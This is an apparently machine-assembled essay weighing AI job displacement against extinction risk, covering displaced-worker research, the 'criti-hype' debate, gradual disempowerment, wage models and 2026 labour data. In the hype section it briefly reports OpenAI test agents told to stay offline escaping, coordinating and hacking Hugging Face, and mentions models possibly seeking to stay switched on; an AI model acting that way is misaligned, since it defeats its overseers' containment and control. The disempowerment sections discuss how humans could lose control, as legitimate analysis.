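Losing a job can also harm workers' health. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched Pennsylvania earnings records to national death records for men who had been in their jobs a long time. In the years just after losing those jobs, the men died at a rate 50–100% higher than similar men who kept theirs. If four in a thousand such men would normally die in a year, six to eight would die at the higher rate.

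Suppose a man of 45 has worked for the same employer for ten years and earns $60,000, and his wife earns $40,000. If he loses his job and his earnings fall by the Pennsylvania average, the household will have about $24,000 less in the first year and still $16,000 less in the fifth. On Davis and von Wachter's figures, his losses over 20 years come to $84,000 if unemployment is low and $168,000 if it is high, equivalent to a pay cut of 11% or 22% throughout. A year of unemployment benefits would help only at the start.

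### From plant closures to AI

The Pennsylvania workers were mostly men, and three-quarters of them came from manufacturing. Only about 18% of Americans who lost jobs in those years had as much seniority as they did. AI may threaten quite different workers, including young people and office workers.

Earnings losses were small for office workers. Five years after losing their jobs, people from finance, insurance and real estate were earning only 3.5% less than expected, compared with 40% less for people from steel and other primary metals. Jacobson and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Skills in finance may transfer easily between employers, or finance may have been growing, so that jobs were easy to find. If growth was the reason, the result gives no grounds to expect a similar recovery for people in an industry that AI is shrinking.

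Changing fields was also costly. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job were earning 17–19% less after five years, while those who left manufacturing were earning 38% less. When one plant closes, another may still be able to use its workers' skills. But if AI can do a task, every employer can buy the same software, so more people may have to change occupation. The difference in recovery between people who change occupation and those who don't is central to the model of job loss in Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*.

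The size of the loss also depends on the state of the economy. After five years it was 34% for people who lost jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, when work there was scarce, and 19% for people who lost jobs in Philadelphia in 1985. Layoffs during an AI boom might therefore do less damage than the same number during a slump.

None of these studies covers graduates whom nobody hires. The nearest evidence is that people who start work during a recession have persistently lower earnings. Huckfeldt attributes this to employers in skilled occupations raising their hiring standards in bad times. Employers might do the same if AI took over the tasks they used to give beginners, but that is a guess.

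An experienced worker whose skills have lost their value everywhere could easily lose as much as the Pennsylvanians did, and someone in a growing field would probably lose much less. Nobody can tell from research on plant closures how many people AI will put in either position.

### Certainty and what governments can do

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that researchers have documented AI's present harms and proposed solutions to them, while forecasts become less useful the further ahead they reach. They add that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, even though one could wipe it out, because other problems are more pressing. They compare the case for making AI extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation is reason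 enough to believe in God.

The comparison works against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but not against someone who puts the risk at 1%, or against Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning, because AI systems need people to run mines, power plants and chip factories, and automating all of that would take a long time and give people chances to step in. This is a reason to postpone work on the problem only if people would notice in time and be able to act.

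The near-term side also relies on a forecast, since it has to estimate how many people will lose their jobs to AI. But a support system built for AI layoffs would be worthwhile even if AI caused none, because many people lose their jobs for other reasons. About 20 million Americans lost jobs to plant closings and permanent layoffs in the 1980s, including 1.5 million in 1988, when the labour market was fairly strong.

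This argument also makes AI less special. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, complains that scholars who say they care about harm spend their time on fashionable new technologies that aren't yet causing much of it. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises his advice to choose topics by where people are suffering now. Someone who followed it might study layoffs in general and treat AI as one cause among many.

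People can also worry about AI's present harms without focusing on jobs. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, opens with an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces were already on their way to board the ship when officials caught the mistake. Marcetic then discusses AI targeting in war and students who no longer write their own essays. Anyone who puts livelihoods ahead of these harms has to argue that wages matter more or affect more people.

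Job loss is also harder to remedy than it may seem. Workers who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession, a quarter of a century after the Pennsylvania layoffs, suffered similar long-term earnings losses, so whatever governments had tried in between hadn't solved the problem. But a government that tries a policy can at least find out within a few years whether people's earnings recover, while nobody can check in the same way whether a policy has lowered the risk of extinction.

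### Who gets a say

The argument for giving people a democratic say over AI doesn't depend on a forecast. If people have a right to a say over their working conditions, they have it whether AI eliminates 1% of jobs or half of them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan observes that people can debate transport policy without knowing how engines work. In the same way, they can decide whether the police should use predictive software without understanding the mathematics. He wants workers to take part in decisions about the systems that manage them, and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over contentious uses of AI.

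O'Sullivan fears that talk of extinction takes this right away by making public debate seem like a luxury and leaving decisions to the few people who claim to understand the danger. Emergencies do sometimes have this effect. But Sanders and Casar are elected, and the bill they promised would take the decision about superintelligence away from the companies.

The principle that people should have a say in technology that affects them is persuasive, but it doesn't put jobs ahead of survival. Nobody asked call-centre workers whether they wanted AI in their workplace or whether they wanted a superintelligence. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* applies the same principle to AI companies, asking why they should have so much power over the future, whether or not extinction is likely. People not yet born have less say than anyone. The argument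 is therefore a strong reason not to leave AI to the companies that build it, but it gives little help in choosing between the two framings.

### The charge that talk of extinction is political

O'Sullivan also argues that talk of superintelligence turns practical questions, including worker displacement, into "abstract philosophical puzzles about consciousness and control". This, he says, lets executives pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investment, little regulation and the power to decide. As evidence that governments have adopted this framing, he cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned labour but put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. President Trump had revoked the order before the essay appeared.

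Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who warns that a product could end humanity is also advertising how powerful it is. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour applies the word to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to Hubinger's public support for him.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are probably the best-known critics of this kind. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat warnings of extinction as part of a scam and describe today's language models as elaborate autocomplete, programs that string words together without understanding them. They also criticize allies who take up such warnings. The notes to their May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, lament Senator Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

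*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks, but it doesn't claim that anyone promotes those fears to sell something. This is a form of the distraction hypothesis, which could be true whatever the motives of the people who worry about extinction.

The day after Jacobin published Seymour's article, it ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that Silicon Valley has oversold a good deal, including cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that many predicted catastrophes never came. But he points out that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is that false alarms make people slow to respond to a real one, not that there are no wolves, so they need to keep looking at the evidence.

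Phillips's evidence includes OpenAI's test agents, which were told to stay off the web but got out, worked together and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He adds that many people calling for precautions have little to gain from hype, such as independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. These examples show that AI can be dangerous and that self-interest doesn't explain every warning. They don't show that extinction is likely, and Phillips doesn't claim they do. He thinks someone can doubt that extinction is likely and still expect far worse dangers than the critics of hype do.

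Seymour himself accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He rejects their warning because he thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and so can't develop new ones, such as staying switched on. In his view, researchers who say a model has a goal are only describing a regular pattern in its output. He may be right about the word "goal", but whether a model is dangerous depends on what it does, as with a guided missile, which has no inner life either.

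A speaker's motive is a good reason to discount a claim that rests on the speaker's word. Hubinger's 10% is partly such a claim, since outsiders can't see how he arrived at it, and his employer may gain if people think its products are powerful. But pointing out a motive doesn't refute an argument whose steps anyone can check. Some motives also favor the opposite view. One of the four people who wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is a vice president at Google, which might prefer that governments didn't regulate AI like nuclear weapons, but that doesn't make the article wrong.

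The test is also a problem for anyone who worries about jobs, because if commercial interest is enough to dismiss warnings of extinction, it is also enough to dismiss Amodei's warnings about unemployment. Telling customers that a product can replace their staff is at least as good a sales pitch as telling them it may kill everyone. According to In These Times, Anthropic implied to investors that its potential market was worth $40 trillion a year, a figure derived largely from what the world's knowledge workers earn.

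### Mass unemployment or worse work

Bender and Hanna accept that consequence. In October 2025 Sanders's Senate committee staff published a report predicting that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, objected that the staff had used ChatGPT to make the forecast, had quoted Amodei and Elon Musk uncritically, and hadn't spoken to any of the workers under threat. It argued that the senator should look at what automation actually does to people at work.

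On this view, the main harms are weaker bargaining power, closer surveillance and worse jobs. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, writes that AI is mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. In an October interview for *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026), Hanna said that "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". Hayes added that some people have lost work to AI, but employers far more often use it to watch, control and devalue workers. O'Sullivan gives the example of Amazon warehouses, where handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind.

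Others on the left think this is complacent. Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025) agrees that AI companies need the public to believe they can replace labour, but says that dismissing their predictions as hype is a way of coping with an unnerving prospect. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) says the British left should give up the idea that AI is fancy autocomplete or a marketing ploy.

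The disagreement has practical consequences because employers can pressure workers with the threat of replacement even if the software doesn't work. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* describes companies that use this threat to make people work harder for less pay. Some announced that AI had taken over jobs, then quietly rehired the workers or brought in gig workers. The Nation (2026) similarly accuses bosses of using AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted in order to cut costs. If so, a politician who forecasts mass replacement may strengthen the employers' threat, while one who calls it all hype may leave people unprepared.

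The research on displaced workers supports both sides. If a man earning $60,000 knows that people in his position usually end up $16,000 a year worse off after losing their jobs, he has a strong reason to accept a pay cut to $50,000. His employer can use this to lower his pay without firing him or installing any new technology. Something like this may have happened in Pennsylvania, where workers who kept their jobs at struggling firms also lost earnings, about a fifth as much as those who lost their jobs. But those firms also had less money for wages, so the threat of layoffs may not fully explain the losses.

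The argument about bargaining power is also easier to defend than the claim that AI can't do the work, which weakens as models improve. Blix points out in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that nearly all of the problems would remain if all the hype disappeared, because they come from what people use AI to do.

The two sides need different evidence. A forecast of mass unemployment is wrong if most people still have jobs by the forecast date. The claim that AI is making jobs worse could be true even when unemployment is low, so it has to be checked against pay, hours, monitoring and how often people dare to quit.

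## The view that job loss and loss of human control are one problem

Some people think the two framings describe one problem at different stages. Governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and this need gives ordinary people much of their power. If AI meets the need instead, people lose their incomes and their best means of making anyone in charge listen to them. Humanity could then lose control of its future without any machine trying to seize it.

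People who hold this third view take the point about workers' bargaining power and apply it to a whole population and its government.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. It describes a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people's work less. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café, for example, depends on customers who have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work.

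States depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. A government that relies on soldiers and police can't mistreat their families too badly, and its forces may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think needs like these, more than goodwill, pushed states to build schools and extend political rights.

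A government that cancels an election today still needs millions of people to turn up for work, officials to carry out its instructions and soldiers to clear the streets. If enough of them refuse, it has to back down. If AI runs the factories, drafts the instructions and flies the drones, the government can carry on without them.

People could lose both their jobs and their control without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets faster, cheaper AI decide, and a country whose army relies on people may fall behind its rivals. Expecting these changes speeds them up, because students won't train for a profession they expect AI to take over, and employers won't teach it. All this can happen while each AI system does exactly what its owner wants, so teaching AI to obey, which is the aim of much safety research, wouldn't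 be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever on government payments or investments, but they have little influence over what the economy produces or how the state behaves. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that by standard measures looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this second outcome could end in human extinction.

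*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a parallel argument about culture. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy people to keep it going. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes that criticises other parts of the paper, calls this a great point.

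The argument is strongest if AI replaces nearly all workers. A government whose country has lost a tenth of its jobs to AI still needs the workers in the other nine-tenths, and their strikes still hurt. Kulveit and colleagues don't say how much replacement is too much, and list finding such thresholds as a question for future research. A layoff at a call centre, however bad for the staff, is therefore weak evidence that people are losing control.

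### When automation raises wages and when it destroys them

Whether people will stop being needed is partly a question for economists. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as machines approach the point where they can do everything people can. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, their term for AI that has reached that point.)

They divide all work into tiny tasks of differing complexity. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one limits total output.

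Automation then raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that only people can do, but it also lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. The net effect depends on how quickly the economy builds up capital (machines, buildings and computers), because more capital means more automated work and therefore more demand for the human work that has to go with it.

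Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Labour stays scarce, and people earn more than the machines do, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

When there are more people than are needed for the tasks only humans can do, some have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

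Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and about 61% of tasks automated, so the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks is about 1.6. If capital never grew, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. Putting these values into the model gives output 31% higher than at the start and wages 64% lower, while the labour share falls from 66% to 18%. If capital had tripled in the meantime, wages would be 74% higher than at the start. The same amount of automation can therefore make workers much poorer or much richer, depending on how much capital grows.

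The long-run prediction for wages depends mainly on whether human tasks are assumed to have a maximum complexity. If they do, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually learn to do all of them, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever.

Korinek and Suh also assume that the basic tasks never change. A new occupation, such as writing instructions for chatbots, only combines old tasks in a new way. This removes the usual reassurance that technology creates new jobs, since an AI that can do all the old tasks can also do the new job.

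Two of their scenarios show the contrast:

| | Business as usual | Full automation in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to the complexity of human tasks | None | Yes |
| Pace of automation | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | All tasks within 20 years |
| Growth in output | About 2% a year | Reaches 18% a year |
| Wages | Rise roughly in step with output | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |

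If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation wipes out wages at first, but enough hard tasks remain that wages start recovering around the ninth year, once the economy has built more capital.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites the model as demonstrating that "by default, wages plummet". That claim is too strong, because wages rise throughout one of the four scenarios and recover in another. Korinek, summarising the results himself in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), concludes more cautiously that policy has to be able to adapt because the scenarios differ so much.

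The model also can't show who would gain power, because it has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household's income comes from its investments instead. Concluding that people would be disempowered requires adding that, in reality, most people own little capital.

But everyone in the model still has a job after wages collapse. Workers are then no more valuable to an employer than another machine, so they could lose nearly all their bargaining power without the unemployment rate rising.

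As one solution, Korinek and Suh suggest that a society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even when machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages would keep growing. For people worried about losing control, the jobs of judges and lawmakers would be good ones to reserve first, whatever the effect on wages.

### The comparison with oil states

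Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom up. In their account, companies first stop hiring graduates, then lay off junior staff, and eventually need few managers. They imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They think a boss who likes the staff may keep them for a while, but competitors will replace theirs.

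Most of Drago and Laine's argument is about what governments and companies do next. They think that powerful organisations look after people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI brings in the money instead, a government no longer gets a return on spending on schools. They call the resulting loss of interest in people the intelligence curse.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many are rentier states, which live on income from a resource instead of taxing their people's work. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil states still need some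 people to run the wells, the army and the ministries. Oil states also know oil runs out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries.

Norway is a difficult case for this analogy. It has a lot of oil, but also a healthy democracy, one of the highest standards of living in the world and a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the curse through good government, but argue that it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and that few countries are in that position. They add that freedom around the world has declined for 19 years in a row.

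This reply is weaker than it seems. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. If AI affects countries as oil does, established democracies have some reason for hope.

Drago and Laine's own figures support a better reply. They list Norway among states that get most of their income from resources, but they also report that oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue. Norway still needs its people to work and pay tax, so its experience can't show how a democracy would treat people it didn't need. Neither can the experience of any other country, including those that turned out badly.

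Dictatorships with oil also differ in how well their people live. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-lasting autocrats and resource income slightly above $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. *Position* (2026), which uses the oil comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, says most people in Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the country's record on child deaths.

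Eibl and Hertog explain this by saying that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy people off with public services. Drago and Laine think this wouldn't work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. They may be right, but the point changes their argument. Omanis' ability to cause trouble protected them even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Losing that ability would matter more than losing jobs, and a state could take it away with surveillance while most people still had jobs.

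The record of oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than the word "curse" suggests. Governments that don't depend on their people's work are more likely to neglect them, especially where democracy was already weak, but some have looked after their people well for decades.

### Whether votes and laws would be enough

Retired people do little paid work, and in most rich democracies they still get pensions and health care, partly because they vote. This suggests that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on the legal status of AI systems, similarly argues that someone must receive the money from automation, so governments can redistribute it to people who lose their jobs, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political.

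Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution only moves the problem, because people who live on government payments instead of wages depend entirely on the government continuing to act in their interests. They need the government's money but it no longer needs their taxes, so it gains the economic leverage they used to have. Pensioners have never been in quite this position, because they live among working people who expect to retire themselves.

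Voters would still elect politicians but might have little effect on what the state did. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Laws could become too complicated for people to follow without AI, and checking the AI's decisions would require more AI. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

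History gives some support to the idea that people's political rights depend on how useful they are. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze gave power to small groups of warriors in chariots, while iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, which spread power more widely. But they admit that governments and cultures tend to continue as they are, and that those with an incentive to neglect people won't necessarily do so.

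Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the most likely response: people fighting back. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe one bad development reinforcing another but ignore developments that would slow the process. He expects people to act on what they think AI will do to them, much as depositors who believe a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The biggest upheaval might therefore come before the most powerful AI. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

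That is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it isn't quite true that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance. They ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they propose rules to keep humans in charge of important decisions. They doubt that such rules would last, because following each rule means giving up some of the benefits of AI, and countries that kept those benefits would grow stronger than the rest. Jedlička's alternative isn't very comforting either, since a violent conflict over AI could itself do great harm.

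A commenter on the LessWrong forum finds *Gradual Disempowerment* more convincing as a warning that a few people could gain too much power than as a prediction that all humans will lose it. This seems right about votes and laws, because the owners of AI would have obvious reasons to weaken other people's rights and protect their own. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners, too, would have to hand over decisions they could no longer follow, or lose out to rivals who did. But that holds only if competition stays fierce after a few people have won most of the power.

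Votes and laws could outlast economic leverage, but without some of the support they have always had. People have a better chance of strengthening them while governments still need workers and soldiers.

### Whether slow decline counts as existential

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligence taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Ord had excluded the accumulative kind by defining an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of bad ones.

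Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have blocked the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Fake videos have left people unsure what to believe, and constant surveillance has made them distrust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too divided to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

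In Kasirzadeh's story, job loss makes society fragile but something else causes the collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which nothing breaks down and the economy may be booming. Protecting jobs would remove one source of weakness from Kasirzadeh's story but leave the manipulation, the surveillance and the cyberattack.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach every country, but the world recovered from it. She would also have to show that people couldn't rebuild afterwards.

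*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter test for slow disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Twenty years of mass unemployment followed by a recovery would not qualify, however many lives it ruined, but a world under an AI-run state that nobody could ever change would, even if its people were comfortable.

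Supporters of the third view can accurately call the final state that Kulveit and colleagues fear "existential", because Bostrom's definition covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That permanence is also why longtermist calculations about future generations are relevant. Applying the word to job loss itself stretches its meaning, because people can usually reverse job loss.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses a more modest term, "existential risk factor", which it borrows from Ord. A risk factor needn't be an existential risk itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is war between great powers, which might not kill everyone but could lead countries to build or use weapons that would.

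Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the term to AI that already existed in 2022. They focus on power and information rather than jobs, and the effects they describe do not depend on AI replacing workers. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could make the two countries less willing to cooperate on other dangers. Technology companies can put pressure on governments, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law. Surveillance gives states more power over their citizens.

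Mass job loss fits the definition of a risk factor well. It could leave a country worse at dealing with other threats, and its people angrier and easier to manipulate, even if they eventually found new work. The term doesn't specify how much job loss adds to the danger, which nobody has measured.

### Work as a part of AI safety

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticize AI safety research for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophes such as engineered pandemics while neglecting what AI does to people's work. They argue that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of economic dignity and of people's control over their working lives. They cite Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, to connect this risk to long-term dangers.

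Their list of harms includes automation that moves faster than people can adapt, companies that keep most of the gains, students who learn less because a chatbot does their homework, and artists whose work trains the systems that replace them. They want better unemployment insurance and retraining, more competition among AI companies, labels on AI-generated material, royalties for creators whose work trains AI, and a larger role for workers in making AI policy.

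Hazra and colleagues also argue against the view that safety researchers should work only on catastrophes because the stakes are highest. They say that economic damage can build up into a catastrophe too, which is Kasirzadeh's point, and that people are bad at judging long-term catastrophic risks. The second argument undercuts the first, because a slow economic collapse is also a long-term risk that people may judge badly.

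Most of their proposals would help workers but do little to keep humanity in control. Royalties might save an illustrator's income, but they wouldn't give the public any influence over an AI-run army. Giving workers a say in policy comes closest to addressing the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues, because it would strengthen workers' political power while employers still need them. The rest of the case is mainly an argument for fairness at work, which is reasonable even without the threat of extinction.

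### Sudden loss of control

Full employment and good unions wouldn't stop a superintelligence from seizing power, or make an AI system that broke out of a laboratory and attacked people any less dangerous. Anyone who says that job loss and loss of control are the same problem has to explain how their view accounts for these dangers.

Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as a further risk that needs different research and policies. Kasirzadeh wants both central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who watch how smaller harms build up in different parts of society.

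Drago and Laine want to avert sudden catastrophes with defensive technology. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, a version of their argument for general readers, proposes securing the software that runs infrastructure, blocking engineered pandemics and launching a crash programme to keep AI from going rogue. The article raises concerns about tracking every AI chip or requiring permits to train models. Such controls might prevent a disaster, but they would also determine who owns the technology that does most of the world's work.

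The two dangers can call for conflicting responses. Someone who fears a sudden takeover may want as few people as possible to have the most powerful AI, while someone who fears the intelligence curse wants nearly everyone to have a share in it. Drago and Laine's solution depends on defences good enough to make wide access safe, and they can't yet point to any such defences.

Keeping people in jobs may not prevent gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI that could leave users with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. It distinguishes this from the more permanent and widespread loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how one could feed into the other. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing results that fit human values less well. A government department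 could then keep all its officials and pay them well, while they spent their days approving decisions they no longer understood.

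## What the labour market shows so far

By December 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). In the last week of November, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969. Thanksgiving lowers that week's count a little, but claims had been falling all year, as Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026) explains.

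The same month looked worse for job seekers, as the economy lost 6,000 jobs when economists had expected it to gain more than 90,000. Revisions also cut 78,000 jobs from the totals for September and October, leaving average growth of 47,000 a month over three months. Gould points out in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment fell because people left the labour force. The official rate counts only people looking for work as unemployed. Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose by nearly 4%, so an average hour's pay bought about 1% less than a year earlier.

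These figures are weak evidence about AI's effects. Slow job growth is partly to be expected, because with an ageing population and lower immigration the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed.

### How hiring can fall without layoffs

American employers hired 5.4 million people in September, equal to 3.4% of their workforce, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1%, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Much of that hiring replaces people who quit or retire. A company with 1,000 staff that loses 20 a month this way can shrink by five a month without laying anyone off if it hires only 15 replacements.

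Slow hiring also keeps people in jobs they would like to leave, which opens up fewer vacancies for others and slows hiring further. A report by the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor, which Carbonaro describes, estimated that about 349,000 fewer workers were quitting each month than would be expected from their unhappiness with their careers.

Workers are fairly safe in their jobs in a market like this, but people who are unemployed struggle to find work. Graduates who have never worked usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so claims could stay at a record low even while graduates searched for months.

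If AI is reducing the demand for workers, it may show up first as jobs that never appear. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training for workers, tried to count these jobs. They projected the growth of white-collar jobs between 2005 and 2019 forward to 2026. On that trend there would have been about 33.4 million jobs, but there were only 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

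Fewer than half of the missing jobs are jobs that disappeared. The rest are jobs that employers would have created if the old trend had continued, so the total depends on how long that trend would have lasted without AI. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge may explain part of the gap. The timing of the peak also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. It came in April 2023, only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few companies could have reorganised their offices around it by then.

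RAISE US also has a stake in the problem it is measuring. It started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners. This stake doesn't justify rejecting the number, but it is a good reason to look for evidence that separates the effects of AI from those of interest rates.

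### What "exposure" measures

Most researchers look for that evidence by comparing occupations that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones. One widely used measure, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, starts from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do this, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average of its task scores. For example, an occupation with four tasks that score 1, four that score 0.5 and two that score 0 has an exposure of 0.6.

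The exposure score depends only on what AI could speed up, not on whether an employer has bought the software or what happens to the time it saves. Suppose AI lets every tax adviser handle twice as many clients. The advisers' exposure score is the same whether firms then need more of them or fewer. If lower prices bring in 50% more business, firms need 25% fewer advisers, but if business triples, they need 50% more.

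*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats exposure scores as an upper bound on how much work AI could automate. Eloundou's team estimated that for over 46% of workers, GPT-4 and the software likely to be built on it could speed up more than half of their tasks. This does not mean that 46% of workers would lose their jobs. The bound applies only to the AI that the raters had in mind, and better models would raise it.

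Anthropic publishes another measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people ask its Claude models to do. It separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with Claude's help. The index comes closer to showing what happens in offices, but it covers only Anthropic's customers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper follows the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment in each group by workers' age.

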